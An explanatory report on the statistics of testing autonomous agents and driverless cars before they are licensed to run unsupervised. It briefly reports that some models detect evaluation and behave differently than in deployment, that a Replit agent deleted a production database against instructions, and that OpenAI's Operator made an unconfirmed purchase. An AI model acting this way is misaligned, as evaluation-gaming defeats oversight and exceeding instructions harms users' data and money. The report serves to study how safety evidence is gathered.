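# How much scenario testing is enough to license an autonomous agent for unsupervised operation

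## What a licence based on tests has to establish

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that carries out a task by choosing an action, observing the result and choosing again. A driverless car steers and brakes, a prescribing system uses a patient's answers to choose from a list of drugs, and a software agent built on a large language model (LLM, the technology behind chatbots) works with e-mail, databases and payment systems. Before such an agent works without a person checking each action, someone has to decide that it is safe enough, and much of the evidence for that decision comes from tests.

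The word "agent" has no settled definition. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare the wording of two leading developers. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them by whether the language model directs its own steps and tool use. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an LLM agent by its loop of planning, acting and observing, and note that self-driving cars and chess engines run in loops too. The loop also makes agents awkward to test, because each action changes the situation in which the agent chooses the next one, so a tester cannot simply mark its answers one at a time against a key.

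### Supervision and licences

An agent operates unsupervised when no person reviews each action in time to stop it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user. At the fourth level the user is an approver, who signs off consequential actions. At the fifth the user is an observer, who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. An agent at the fifth level is plainly unsupervised. In practice, so is an agent whose approver clicks "yes" without reading, or one that acts too quickly for anybody to catch. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can spread through a system of agents faster than a person can intervene.

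Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of 695 documented incidents, similarly traces what users can see, stop and undo to the configuration of the deployment rather than to the model alone. A licence therefore has to cover a particular model with particular tools and permissions in a particular setting.

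The licence may be a legally required permit, as for driverless taxis, or a company's own decision to release a product or switch off an approval step. Feng and colleagues propose something in between, an "autonomy certificate" that an outside body would issue after running its own private tests. The certificate would state the agent's highest level of autonomy for one technical specification and one environment, and a change to either could invalidate it. A licence can also be granted in stages, allowing more as evidence accumulates.

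### What a failure rate counts

A hypothetical agent pays a company's invoices. It opens the e-mail, reads the invoice, matches it to an order, checks the supplier's bank details and releases the money. A clerk currently approves every payment, and the company wants to drop that approval.

A trial is one run of the agent on one task, trip or fixed stretch of operation, which the tester scores as failure or no failure. For this agent, the natural trial is one invoice. A failure is a harmful outcome that the tester has specified, preferably before seeing any results. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failures from errors along the way. It classes a malformed command that the agent later corrects as a recovered error, and an unauthorised disclosure as a safety failure whatever the final answer is.

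Whether paying the same invoice twice counts as a failure depends on the definition used. A test that checks only whether the supplier was paid would record a success. Duplicates are a realistic risk because an agent that receives no confirmation cannot tell whether the payment went through. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, UndoBench, in which a simple retry after a lost acknowledgement duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) includes an invoice task and scores duplicate actions separately from task success. Its baseline agent completed that task in 96% to 100% of runs, depending on the fault level. At 96%, a company that pays 50 invoices an hour would have two failures an hour.

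Failures differ in severity, or how bad they are. Holding back a valid invoice annoys a supplier, while paying a fraudster loses the money, and a single count of failures hides the difference. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines the same problem in a car's safety monitor, which can brake when there is no hazard or miss a real one. It shows that records that count failures without giving their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

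The failure rate is the probability of the specified harmful outcome per trial, mile or hour. The unit needs stating every time. Suppose that clearing one invoice takes the agent 100 steps and that it clears 50 invoices an hour. "One failure in 1,000" could then mean any of these:

| One failure in 1,000... | Chance that a given invoice goes wrong | Invoices that go wrong in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
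| steps | 9.5% | about 4,760 |
| invoices | 0.1% | 50 |
| hours | 0.002% | 1 |

If each of N steps succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing all of them without a failure is p^N. An agent that fails in 0.1% of steps therefore completes a 100-step task without a failure about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). Wang and colleagues point out that if each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance falls below one half at 69 steps.

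They offer the formula only as a baseline, because real agents recover from some errors, and one error can make the next more likely. Edits by one coding agent eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit, though harder tasks may explain part of that gap. Wang and colleagues also work through a toy model in which 3% of steps introduce an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance at each further step of becoming irreversible. Raising the chance of recovery per step from zero to 25% raises the chance of completing 100 steps without an irreversible error from about 10% to about 60%. Errors enter at the same rate in both cases, so a company that wants to know the failure rate per invoice should test whole invoices.

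Tests give an upper bound on the failure rate rather than the rate itself. The bound is the highest rate that the results do not rule out at 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, results at least as good as those observed would occur less than one time in twenty.

### Three inferences from tests to use

Getting from a set of test results to a claim about unsupervised operation takes three inferences, and each can fail while the others hold.

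One inference is from a limited number of trials to an error rate. Suppose the invoice agent pays 300 test invoices without a mistake. An agent that gets one invoice in 100 wrong would still pay all 300 correctly about one time in twenty, so the clean record doesn't rule out an error rate near 1%. The company wants to know what *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls the expected error, the average over endlessly many new cases from the same population. One condition for inferring it is that the test cases are independent of the model. If the developer tuned the agent on those same 300 invoices, the clean record shows very little about how it will handle new ones.

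A licence also needs an inference from tested situations to untested ones. A scenario is a situation that the tester puts to the agent, described by its surroundings, other actors and course of events. For example, a supplier might e-mail new bank details the day before a large payment is due. The licence has to cover the agent's whole operational design domain (ODD), a term from driving for the conditions in which a system is designed and permitted to operate. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper* gives the example of a motorway system whose domain is a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions only. The invoice agent's domain might be English-language invoices in dollars from suppliers already on file.

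A failure rate depends on the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation comes up, and the domain does not determine that. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) sets a strict requirement for statistical testing, that the probability of generating a test case must equal the probability of meeting that case in real operation. If the profile changes, the result no longer applies without adjustment. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, calls this limitation one of the main problems of reliability testing. Suppose the company drew its 300 test invoices from March, when nearly all were routine. If it receives credit notes, part deliveries and a wave of fraud attempts in December, the failure rate measured on the March invoices does not describe December.

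A sample drawn from the right profile may include too few rare but important cases. If new bank details appear on 1% of invoices, a faithful sample of 300 contains about three of them, too few to test the case most likely to lose money. The tester can add a few hundred more, but must then weight the results by how often such invoices arrive before quoting an overall rate. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) allow that tests of cars in chosen scenarios can support a failure rate if the assessor accounts for how often those scenarios occur. Coverage, the share of a defined set of situations that the tests include, is not enough on its own to give a failure rate.

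The remaining inference is from how the agent behaves in tests to how it behaves in use. The company tests its agent against a simulated bank that answers instantly and moves no money, whereas the real bank sometimes times out and the agent tries again. The agent might also infer from tidy invoices and made-up supplier names that nothing is at stake, and act differently than it would in real use. Some models can distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour to match, according to the International AI Safety Report, as reported in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The problem is plainer with cars, where Zhao and colleagues found no rigorous method for turning the realism of a driving simulator into a measurable difference in risk.

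More trials of the same kind only make the estimated failure rate under those test conditions more precise. A million payments to a simulated bank would give a very precise estimate of how often the agent fails with that simulation, but wouldn't establish that the same rate holds with a real bank.

Agents that did well in their makers' assessments have later failed in use. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, recall that an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database against instructions, and that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. These incidents alone do not show why the assessments failed to predict them. The failures may have been rare enough that the tests missed them by chance, or the tests may never have included the situations that triggered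 them.

### How low a rate is low enough

Even if all three inferences hold and the company has a credible upper bound on the failure rate per invoice, whether that bound is low enough depends on what a failure does. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, sets limits by severity. It allows minor failure conditions, such as those causing physical discomfort, a probability of up to about one in 1,000 per flight hour. The limit is around one in 100,000 for major conditions and one in 10 million for hazardous ones, which may kill or seriously injure a few people. Catastrophic conditions, which normally destroy the aircraft, must stay at or below about one in a billion.

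No experiment produced that scale. The International Federation of Airworthiness relates aviation's objective of one fatal accident per million hours to the length of a human life, since someone who lives to 100 lives for about 876,000 hours. Lecture slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology reproduce a similar scale for software by the reliability engineer John D. Musa. It allows one failure an hour if each costs $1, one in 1,000 hours at $1,000, and one in a billion hours where hundreds of people would die or the cost would exceed $1 billion. In every row, the rate multiplied by the cost is roughly a dollar an hour, so each rate is the expected hourly loss the owner will accept divided by the cost of a failure. The table therefore rests on a judgment about how much loss is acceptable and another that values one or two deaths at around $1 million.

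However, expected loss does not distinguish a thousand losses of $100 from one loss of $100,000, which is harder for a company to absorb. Rabanser and colleagues calculate risk as the probability of a violation times its severity, but they exclude it from their overall reliability score because an average can hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

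The acceptable error rate also depends on whether the harm can be reversed. A known supplier will usually return a duplicate payment after a phone call but a fraudster won't, so the company should tolerate a much lower rate of payments to fraudsters. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts an agent that makes irreversible external payments with little review in a different risk tier from one that drafts internal memos, even if both run on the same model. It argues that when a harm is irreversible and larger than the institution is prepared to bear, detection and repair are not enough, and the agent must either lack permission for the action or hand it to a separate process with its own authorisation. Alongside its one-in-a-billion target, the FAA has a comparable rule that no single failure may result in a catastrophic condition. The invoice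 company could, for example, use a bank that refuses large transfers to new accounts, whatever the agent requests. The tests would then only have to support a claim about smaller losses, which is much easier.

The number of uses also matters, because an error rate that each customer accepts may be too high for a regulator who is responsible for the total. At one misdirected payment per 100,000 invoices, a company that pays 100,000 invoices a year expects to lose one payment a year, and may well accept that. If the vendor sells the same agent to 1,000 such companies, the expected total is 1,000 a year. The losses may also come in clusters, because copies of one agent share its flaws, and a fraudster who finds wording that fools one copy can try it on all of them. Reid and colleagues warn of such correlated failures.

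Someone still has to choose the number, and every choice has drawbacks. Nidhi Kalra set out the options for cars in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). Requiring perfection would keep people driving, and crashes were then killing about 30,000 people a year in the United States. Requiring driverless cars to beat the average driver, which sounds sensible, may give manufacturers a reason to stop improving them once they do. Allowing cars that are slightly worse than people could save more lives in the end if early use speeds up improvement, or it could provoke a backlash that destroys the industry. A regulator can use statistics to work out how much evidence each standard would require, but has to choose the standard on other grounds. For the invoice agent, the obvious comparison is with the clerk, whose error rate the company has probably never measured.

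## How many failure-free trials support a claimed failure rate

Suppose the company decides it can accept one wrong payment in 1,000 invoices. The simplest check is a zero-failure test, which the agent passes only if it makes no mistake in a number of trials that the tester fixes in advance. An agent with a failure rate of p per trial gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1−p)^n. The tester wants an agent at the limit to have at most a 5% chance of passing, so n has to satisfy

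(1−p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1−p). For small p, ln(1−p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3.00, so n must be at least roughly 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed (95% confidence) | Time for one invoice agent, at 50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 60 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 25 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 6.8 years |

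By the same formula, n trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n. Lowering that bound tenfold takes ten times as many trials. Raising the confidence level to 99% takes only about half as many again, or roughly 4.6/p trials to support a claimed failure rate of p.

The 95% is the chance that an agent right at the limit would fail the test, not the chance that an agent that passes is better than the limit. Suppose 100 agents take the 2,995-invoice test. Ninety have a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 invoices, and ten never fail. All ten perfect agents pass, along with four or five of the others, so nearly a third of the agents that pass are no better than the limit. To estimate the chance that a particular agent is better than the limit, an assessor needs some idea, before the test, of how good such agents tend to be.

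### What the count assumes

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If the 2,995 invoices come from 30 suppliers who each use one template, an agent that reads a supplier's first invoice correctly will probably read the rest correctly too, so the test provides much less evidence than 2,995 independent trials would. Salako and Muhammad make the same assumption about successive decisions by a car's safety monitor and describe it as approximate at best.

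The agent must also stay the same throughout, because a new model version or a rewritten prompt may change its failure rate. The invoices must be a fair sample of those it will handle in use. The tester must also score every trial correctly, which is difficult when the limit is low.

Suppose the scoring program catches only 80% of wrong payments. A clean score on 2,995 invoices then supports a bound of one wrong payment in 800 rather than one in 1,000, and supporting the original bound would take about 3,740 invoices. If the program also flags one correct payment in 1,000 as wrong, even a perfect agent has only a 5% chance of a clean score on the 2,995 invoices. People can recheck the few flagged payments, but to find the missed errors, they would also have to recheck payments the program marked as correct.

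### Why good agents fail strict tests

An agent that pays one invoice in 2,000 wrongly has half the failure rate the company allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 invoices without a mistake. The chance that a good enough agent passes is called the power of the test. An agent would need a failure rate of about one in 28,000 to have a 90% chance of passing.

The tester can raise the power by allowing a few failures and lengthening the test, so that an agent at the limit still passes at most 5% of the time. The number of trials rises from 3.00/p with no failures allowed to 4.74/p with one, 6.30/p with two and 7.75/p with three. For a limit of one in 1,000, that gives:

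| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance of passing at 1 in 2,000 | At 1 in 5,000 | At 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 75% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 87% | 97% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 46% | 93% | 99% |

Allowing three failures greatly helps an agent whose failure rate is a fifth of the limit. It helps less when the rate is half the limit, because distinguishing a rate of one in 2,000 from one in 1,000 requires a test that allows many more than three failures.

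The standards body ASTM calls the chance of rejecting an acceptable product the producer's risk. Testers who plan only for confidence tend to forget it. A popular "three times rule" for equipment sets the test at three times the required mean time between failures and allows one failure, which gives 80% confidence. STAT T&E COE (2013), a test-planning centre at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, objects that the rule does not account for power, so acceptable systems fail. Equipment that runs twice as long between failures as required would fail this test 44% of the time.

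If a company's agent fails once in 2,995 invoices and the company then extends the test to 4,742 to claim the one-failure result, an agent at the limit has two chances to pass. This raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Repeating the whole test raises the probability further, and an agent at the limit is more likely than not to pass at least once in 14 attempts.

A sequential test includes the option of running more trials in its rule from the start. In the version the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the tester chooses an unacceptable failure rate, here one in 1,000, and a good one, say one in 5,000. After every trial, the tester calculates how many times more likely the results so far would be at the unacceptable rate than at the good one. A failure multiplies this ratio by five, and a clean trial lowers it by about 0.08%. If the tester tolerates a 5%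 risk of accepting an agent at the unacceptable rate and a 10% risk of rejecting one at the good rate, then under Wald's approximation the tester accepts the agent when the ratio falls to 0.05/0.90 and rejects it when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.10.

Under this rule the agent passes after about 3,610 invoices without a failure, and each failure adds about 2,010 more. Two failures in the first 1,200 invoices end the test with a rejection. An agent that fails once in 5,000 invoices passes about 94% of the time, and the test takes about 5,300 invoices on average. The fixed test with three failures allowed gives nearly the same result for each agent but takes 7,752 invoices. However, an agent that never fails has to process about 600 more invoices under this rule than in the zero-failure test.

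### Miles without a death

Road deaths are so rare that even the zero-failure test would be very long. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, treated each mile as a trial and calculated that driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least that safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

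Kalra notes in a RAND commentary that 10,000 cars would cover the distance in six weeks. The difficulty is therefore mostly timing, because a company can collect the evidence quickly once it has a large fleet on the road, but the regulator wants the evidence before allowing that fleet. Less serious outcomes are much easier to test. To show that its injury rate is no higher than the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take two months.

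These figures assume a constant risk per mile and no deaths at all. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are better than people if they do sometimes kill someone. For cars that are 20% safer than human drivers, accounts of the report differ because it contains two answers. If p is the human rate and q the lower rate of the cars, the formula is

n = q × [(1.645 + z)/(p − q)]²

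where 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and z depends on the power. With z = 0 the answer is 5 billion miles, but the test then has only 50% power, so cars that really are 20% safer would fail to show it half the time. With z = 0.842 the power is 80% and the distance is 11 billion miles, which would take the 100 cars 518 years.

The distances are so large because the two death counts are close together. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would be involved in about 54 deaths and the safer cars in about 43. Chance alone moves a count of 43 up or down by six or seven, so a difference of 11 is barely detectable. For cars that are 5% safer, Kalra and Paddock calculate a distance of 215 billion miles. Even that is optimistic, because they treat the human rate as fixed and exactly known, but it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

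Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes Kalra and Paddock's estimate of billions of miles, arguing that their formula relies on a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. Using a different method, he calculates that fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China need only millions of miles, while a fleet in Sweden, where fatal crashes are already very rare, would need 1.9 billion.

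The approximation cannot explain most of the gap, because it is reasonably accurate at 43 deaths. Young asks how far a fleet with between zero and ten fatal crashes must drive before its upper bound falls below the human rate. If the human rate is the US death rate, a fleet that almost never kills anyone can pass that test in a few hundred million miles, while a fleet only slightly safer than people needs billions. The amount of testing a car needs therefore depends heavily on how safe it is, which nobody knows when planning the test.

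### The argument that testing can never be enough

Aviation requires far lower failure rates than road traffic, and two papers from 1993 argued that no feasible test could establish them. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or one in 10 billion hours. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Butler and Finelli calculate that the tester would have to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years, to keep the risk of rejecting a good system at 5% and the risk of accepting one ten times worse at 1%.

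Developers usually fix faults as they appear, but extrapolating from the improvement does not avoid impractically long tests. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation with data from an earlier experiment, in which removing six bugs cut one program's failure probability from near certainty to less than one in 1,000 per input. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 bugs were removed. Finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years, because the bugs that cause frequent failures are found first and the remaining ones rarely cause failures.

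Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Its mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

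Butler and Finelli acknowledge an exception for systems that rarely receive input, which matters more for software agents than it did for aircraft. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so a rate of one failure in 10 billion hours allows almost no failures per input. A system that receives one input a day can meet the same hourly requirement with a much higher failure rate per input. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. They dismiss this case because slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and checking the answers also takes time. Both objections apply to an agent that spends a minute on an invoice, but a company can at least run thousands of copies in parallel.

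Littlewood and Strigini asked a more practical question: after a long clean record, how likely is another clean stretch? The calculation needs a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the assessor believes about the failure rate before the test. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Let r be the agent's chance of completing one trial cleanly. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, n clean trials turn the uniform prior into a distribution with density (n+1)r^n. The chance of m more clean trials is the average of r^m over that distribution:

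∫₀¹ (n+1) r^(n+m) dr = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

When m equals n, the result is barely more than one half, so an assessor who knows nothing else should expect a clean run to be followed by an equally long one only about half the time. Littlewood and Strigini derive the equivalent result in hours, and conclude that someone with no prior beliefs must observe a billion clean hours to have even odds of a billion more. For the invoice agent, 2,995 clean payments give a 95% chance of a further clean run of only 157 payments, or about three hours' work.

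The odds depend on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, gives about a 71% chance of another failure-free run as long as the test. For a run 100 times as long, the chance is 1% under the uniform prior and 10% under the Jeffreys prior, so neither would justify a licence for years of operation. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that complete ignorance before testing is unrealistic. In their example, an assessor who concludes after 1,000 hours of testing that a system has a median life of a million hours must already have given it a 46% chance of lasting that long, so the test adds almost nothing.

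Industries handle this problem differently. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that Western aviation regulators do not ask for statistical evidence about design faults and accept proof that the developer followed good practice. The British nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good practice and for independent checks that include statistical testing. It can ask for statistical testing because no single safety system in a nuclear plant has to be nearly perfect. Littlewood and Strigini quote a British guideline under which safety assessments could never assume that critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A test of 29,956 demands without a failure can support that figure, and other layers of protection have to provide any further safety the plant needs.

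In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) maintain that their argument still holds, but they object to readers who say they set a fixed limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. By 2011, cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the scoring mattered more.

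### What earlier evidence can contribute

An assessor usually has some evidence about a system's safety before testing begins. For example, a driverless car may have a separate safety monitor that stops the car when the main system makes a dangerous choice and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. If that verification justifies some confidence in the car before the road test, the assessor can use Bayes' theorem to combine it with the test results, and the test may require fewer miles.

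Turning the evidence into a prior is difficult because Bayes' theorem needs a probability for every possible failure rate, while an assessor might reasonably say only "I am 90% confident that the car meets its target". Bishop and colleagues warn that assessors often fill in the rest with a mathematically convenient curve, and so base their conclusions on assumptions they cannot justify. When a test produces few failures or none, those assumptions strongly affect the result.

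Strigini, Zhao, Bishop, Povyakalo and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as the 90%. The reported confidence is the lowest that any prior fitting this statement gives after the test.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to Kalra and Paddock's question. Suppose a company aims for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and its engineering evidence justifies 90% confidence that the car meets that goal. How many death-free miles must the car drive to justify 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver?

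The least favourable prior consistent with this evidence has two points. It puts the 90% exactly at the target, the worst rate that still counts as success, and the remaining 10% just above the human rate, where a bad car is hardest to expose. If θ is the prior confidence, ε the target and p the human rate, the confidence after n death-free miles is

θ(1−ε)^n / [θ(1−ε)^n + (1−θ)(1−p)^n]

The assessor's confidence that the car meets the target reaches 95% after 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. A car at the target rate would almost certainly cover that distance without a death, while a car at the human rate would do so about 47% of the time. The death-free miles therefore cut the assessor's doubt roughly in half, from 10% to 5%.

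An assessor with only 10% prior confidence needs 476 million miles, far more than in the classical calculation. The two methods require the same distance when prior confidence is close to 50%. At 95%, the formula requires no driving, because the assessor already believes what the test is meant to show. The same method applies to less extreme failure rates. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that an invoice agent fails at most once in 10,000 payments would need about 830 failure-free payments to claim a rate of at most one in 1,000, compared with 2,995 without the prior.

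The shorter test is adequate only if the prior is justified. If the evidence about the car justified 50% confidence instead of 90%, the same 69 million miles would leave the assessor 68% confident instead of 95%. If it justified 10%, the assessor would end up 19% confident. The shorter test is also more likely to pass an unsafe car. A car twice as deadly as a human driver has a 22% chance of covering 69 million miles without killing anyone, but only about a 0.25% chance of covering 275 million.

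A death during the test raises the required mileage more than it does in the classical calculation. Zhao and colleagues consider a stricter claim, of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles, with the same 90% prior. Their formula requires about 186 million miles if nobody dies and 3.9 billion if one person does. The prior allows that the car may be almost perfect, and a death is strong evidence against that. In the least favourable prior, the 90% then moves to the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, where a death is least likely.

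The method also has limits that more driving cannot remove. Zhao and colleagues show that the test cannot support a claim stricter than the target in the prior, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the car is safer than that target. They also warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different question. For example, the prior that gives the highest expected death rate differs from the one that gives the lowest confidence in a bound, and swapping them produces results that are too optimistic. Like Kalra and Paddock's calculation, theirs assumes that miles are independent and the car does not change.

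Bishop and colleagues suggest a weaker claim, such as a 90% probability that a fleet causes no accidents in the next year, instead of a death rate that must hold indefinitely. The weaker claim takes much less evidence to support.

Whichever claim the company makes, it has to justify the prior confidence, and a new kind of agent has little history to draw on. Littlewood and Strigini consider using the development method's record. If a method has succeeded in all n earlier projects and the assessor starts from ignorance, the chance that it succeeds again is (n+1)/(n+2). Reaching 90% takes eight earlier agents, sufficiently similar to the new one, that all met their target. Someone would first have to show that each of them did, which would take billions of miles per car if the target were 100 times better than human drivers.

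## Estimating failure rates too low to observe directly

Besides drawing on earlier evidence, a tester can save trials by making failures happen more often and then correcting for having done so.

Without such a method, a tester has to estimate a very low failure rate by counting failures. If an agent fails once in a million trials, estimating the rate to within about 10% requires about 100 failures, since chance moves a count of 100 up or down by about 10. Observing that many failures would take about 100 million trials, or 228 years for the invoice agent at 50 invoices an hour.

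### Making failures common and correcting for it

In importance sampling, the tester draws trials from an altered version of the agent or its surroundings, called the proposal, in which failures are common. Each failure then counts as a fraction instead of as one. This fraction, the weight, is the probability of that trial in real use, p(x), divided by its probability under the proposal, q(x). After n trials, the estimate is

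failure rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the failed trials

Suppose one invoice in 100,000 comes from a fraudster, the agent pays one in ten of these invoices, and it makes no other mistakes. Its failure rate is then one in a million. The tester gives the agent only fraudulent invoices, which are 100,000 times more common in the test than in real use, so each failure has a weight of 1/100,000. In 900 trials the agent makes about 90 wrong payments, so the estimated failure rate is 90/900 × 1/100,000, or one in a million. If r is the failure rate in the test and n is the number of trials, the relative error is √((1−r)/(rn)), which is 10% here. The test takes 18 hours.

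This proposal is ideal because it makes every possible failure more common by the same factor. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give the general formula:

(relative error)² = (1 − r + D)/(rn)

D measures how unevenly the proposal favours some failures over others, and is zero in the ideal case. If D were 10, the same precision would take 10,900 trials instead of 900.

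A much worse problem arises when the proposal misses one of the ways the agent can fail. Suppose the agent also confuses suppliers with similar names and misdirects nine ordinary payments in a million. Its real failure rate is then ten in a million, but the test on fraudulent invoices still gives one in a million, with an error of 10%. More trials only narrow the error around the wrong figure.

Adding a few ordinary invoices hardly helps. If they make up 1% of the 900 trials, the agent will almost certainly pay all nine correctly. If it got one wrong, that failure would have a weight of about 100 and would push the estimate up to 11%. This happens in roughly one test in 12,000, which is just often enough to make the estimate unbiased, meaning right on average. Nearly every test would still give an estimate of a tenth of the true rate, and nothing in its results would reveal the mistake.

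### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting needs a score for how close each trial came to failure, such as the smallest gap between a car and the vehicles around it. The tester runs a batch of trials, keeps the 10% with the smallest gaps, and starts a new batch from slightly varied copies of them. The tester repeats this with each new batch until some of the cars crash. Multiplying the fractions from each stage gives the crash rate, so six stages at one in ten give a rate of one in a million. If the stages are independent, estimating that rate with 10% precision takes about 32,400 trials in all.

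*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) adapts splitting to small language models. Methods that search for inputs often find none that trigger the rarest outputs, and then return an estimate of zero. Splitting largely avoided this problem, and was usually more accurate than the best rival method when over- and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted for much more, the rival could do better because it tended to overestimate. A licensing body has reason to prefer overestimates, since an underestimate can let an unsafe agent into use.

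Many software agent failures have no obvious score. Yang and colleagues point out that it is clear whether an agent deleted important data, but there may be no natural measure of how close it came to doing so.

### Testing cars in hostile traffic

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) applied importance sampling to driving. The method starts with simulated traffic that behaves like recorded human traffic. A neural network tracks the car under test and sets the probability that one nearby vehicle does something dangerous, such as cutting in, while the other vehicles drive normally. For each manoeuvre, the simulator divides its probability in ordinary traffic by the probability the network set. It multiplies these ratios along the trip to get the weight of any crash.

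Reinforcement learning trains a network by rewarding good outcomes, but driving data contains very little for the network to learn from because almost nothing that happens on a road affects whether there is a crash. The "dense" version removes the uneventful moments from the training data and joins up the rest. In one experiment, this removed 80.5% of the trips completely and 99.3% of all time steps. The network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

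Feng, Sun and colleagues counted how many tests it took until the 90% confidence interval reached no more than 30% either side of the estimated crash rate:

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Hostile traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 400 m of two-lane highway, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 |
| 25 km of three-lane highway, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
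| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 |

The researchers checked the result in simulation by running enough trips in ordinary traffic to observe crashes directly. Over 234 million short trips, the car crashed about once in 6.3 million trips, compared with once in 312 in hostile traffic. After weighting, the two sets of results agreed to within the precision of the tests, both for each type of crash and for severity.

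For the track tests, a real Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove on an empty track while software added virtual vehicles around it. The saving was largest here, but no one can drive a real car through 25 million tests to confirm the answer.

That check matters because one version of the training failed while appearing to succeed. When the network trained on the traffic it was creating, it caused more and more crashes, yet the final estimates of the crash rate were too low, probably because it had concentrated on some kinds of crash and neglected others. Feng, Sun and colleagues could see the error because they had the crash rate from ordinary traffic, which a tester who needs the method would not have.

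*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a partial safeguard against errors in the simulator's model of what is dangerous. The simulator blends natural behaviour with dangerous behaviour. If natural behaviour makes up a tenth of the blend, no single manoeuvre can have a weight above ten, but a crash that takes several neglected manoeuvres can still have a very large weight.

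The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested a newer version of Autoware in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. It estimated a crash rate of one every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also exposed a fault that made the car stop unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, and the developers then fixed it.

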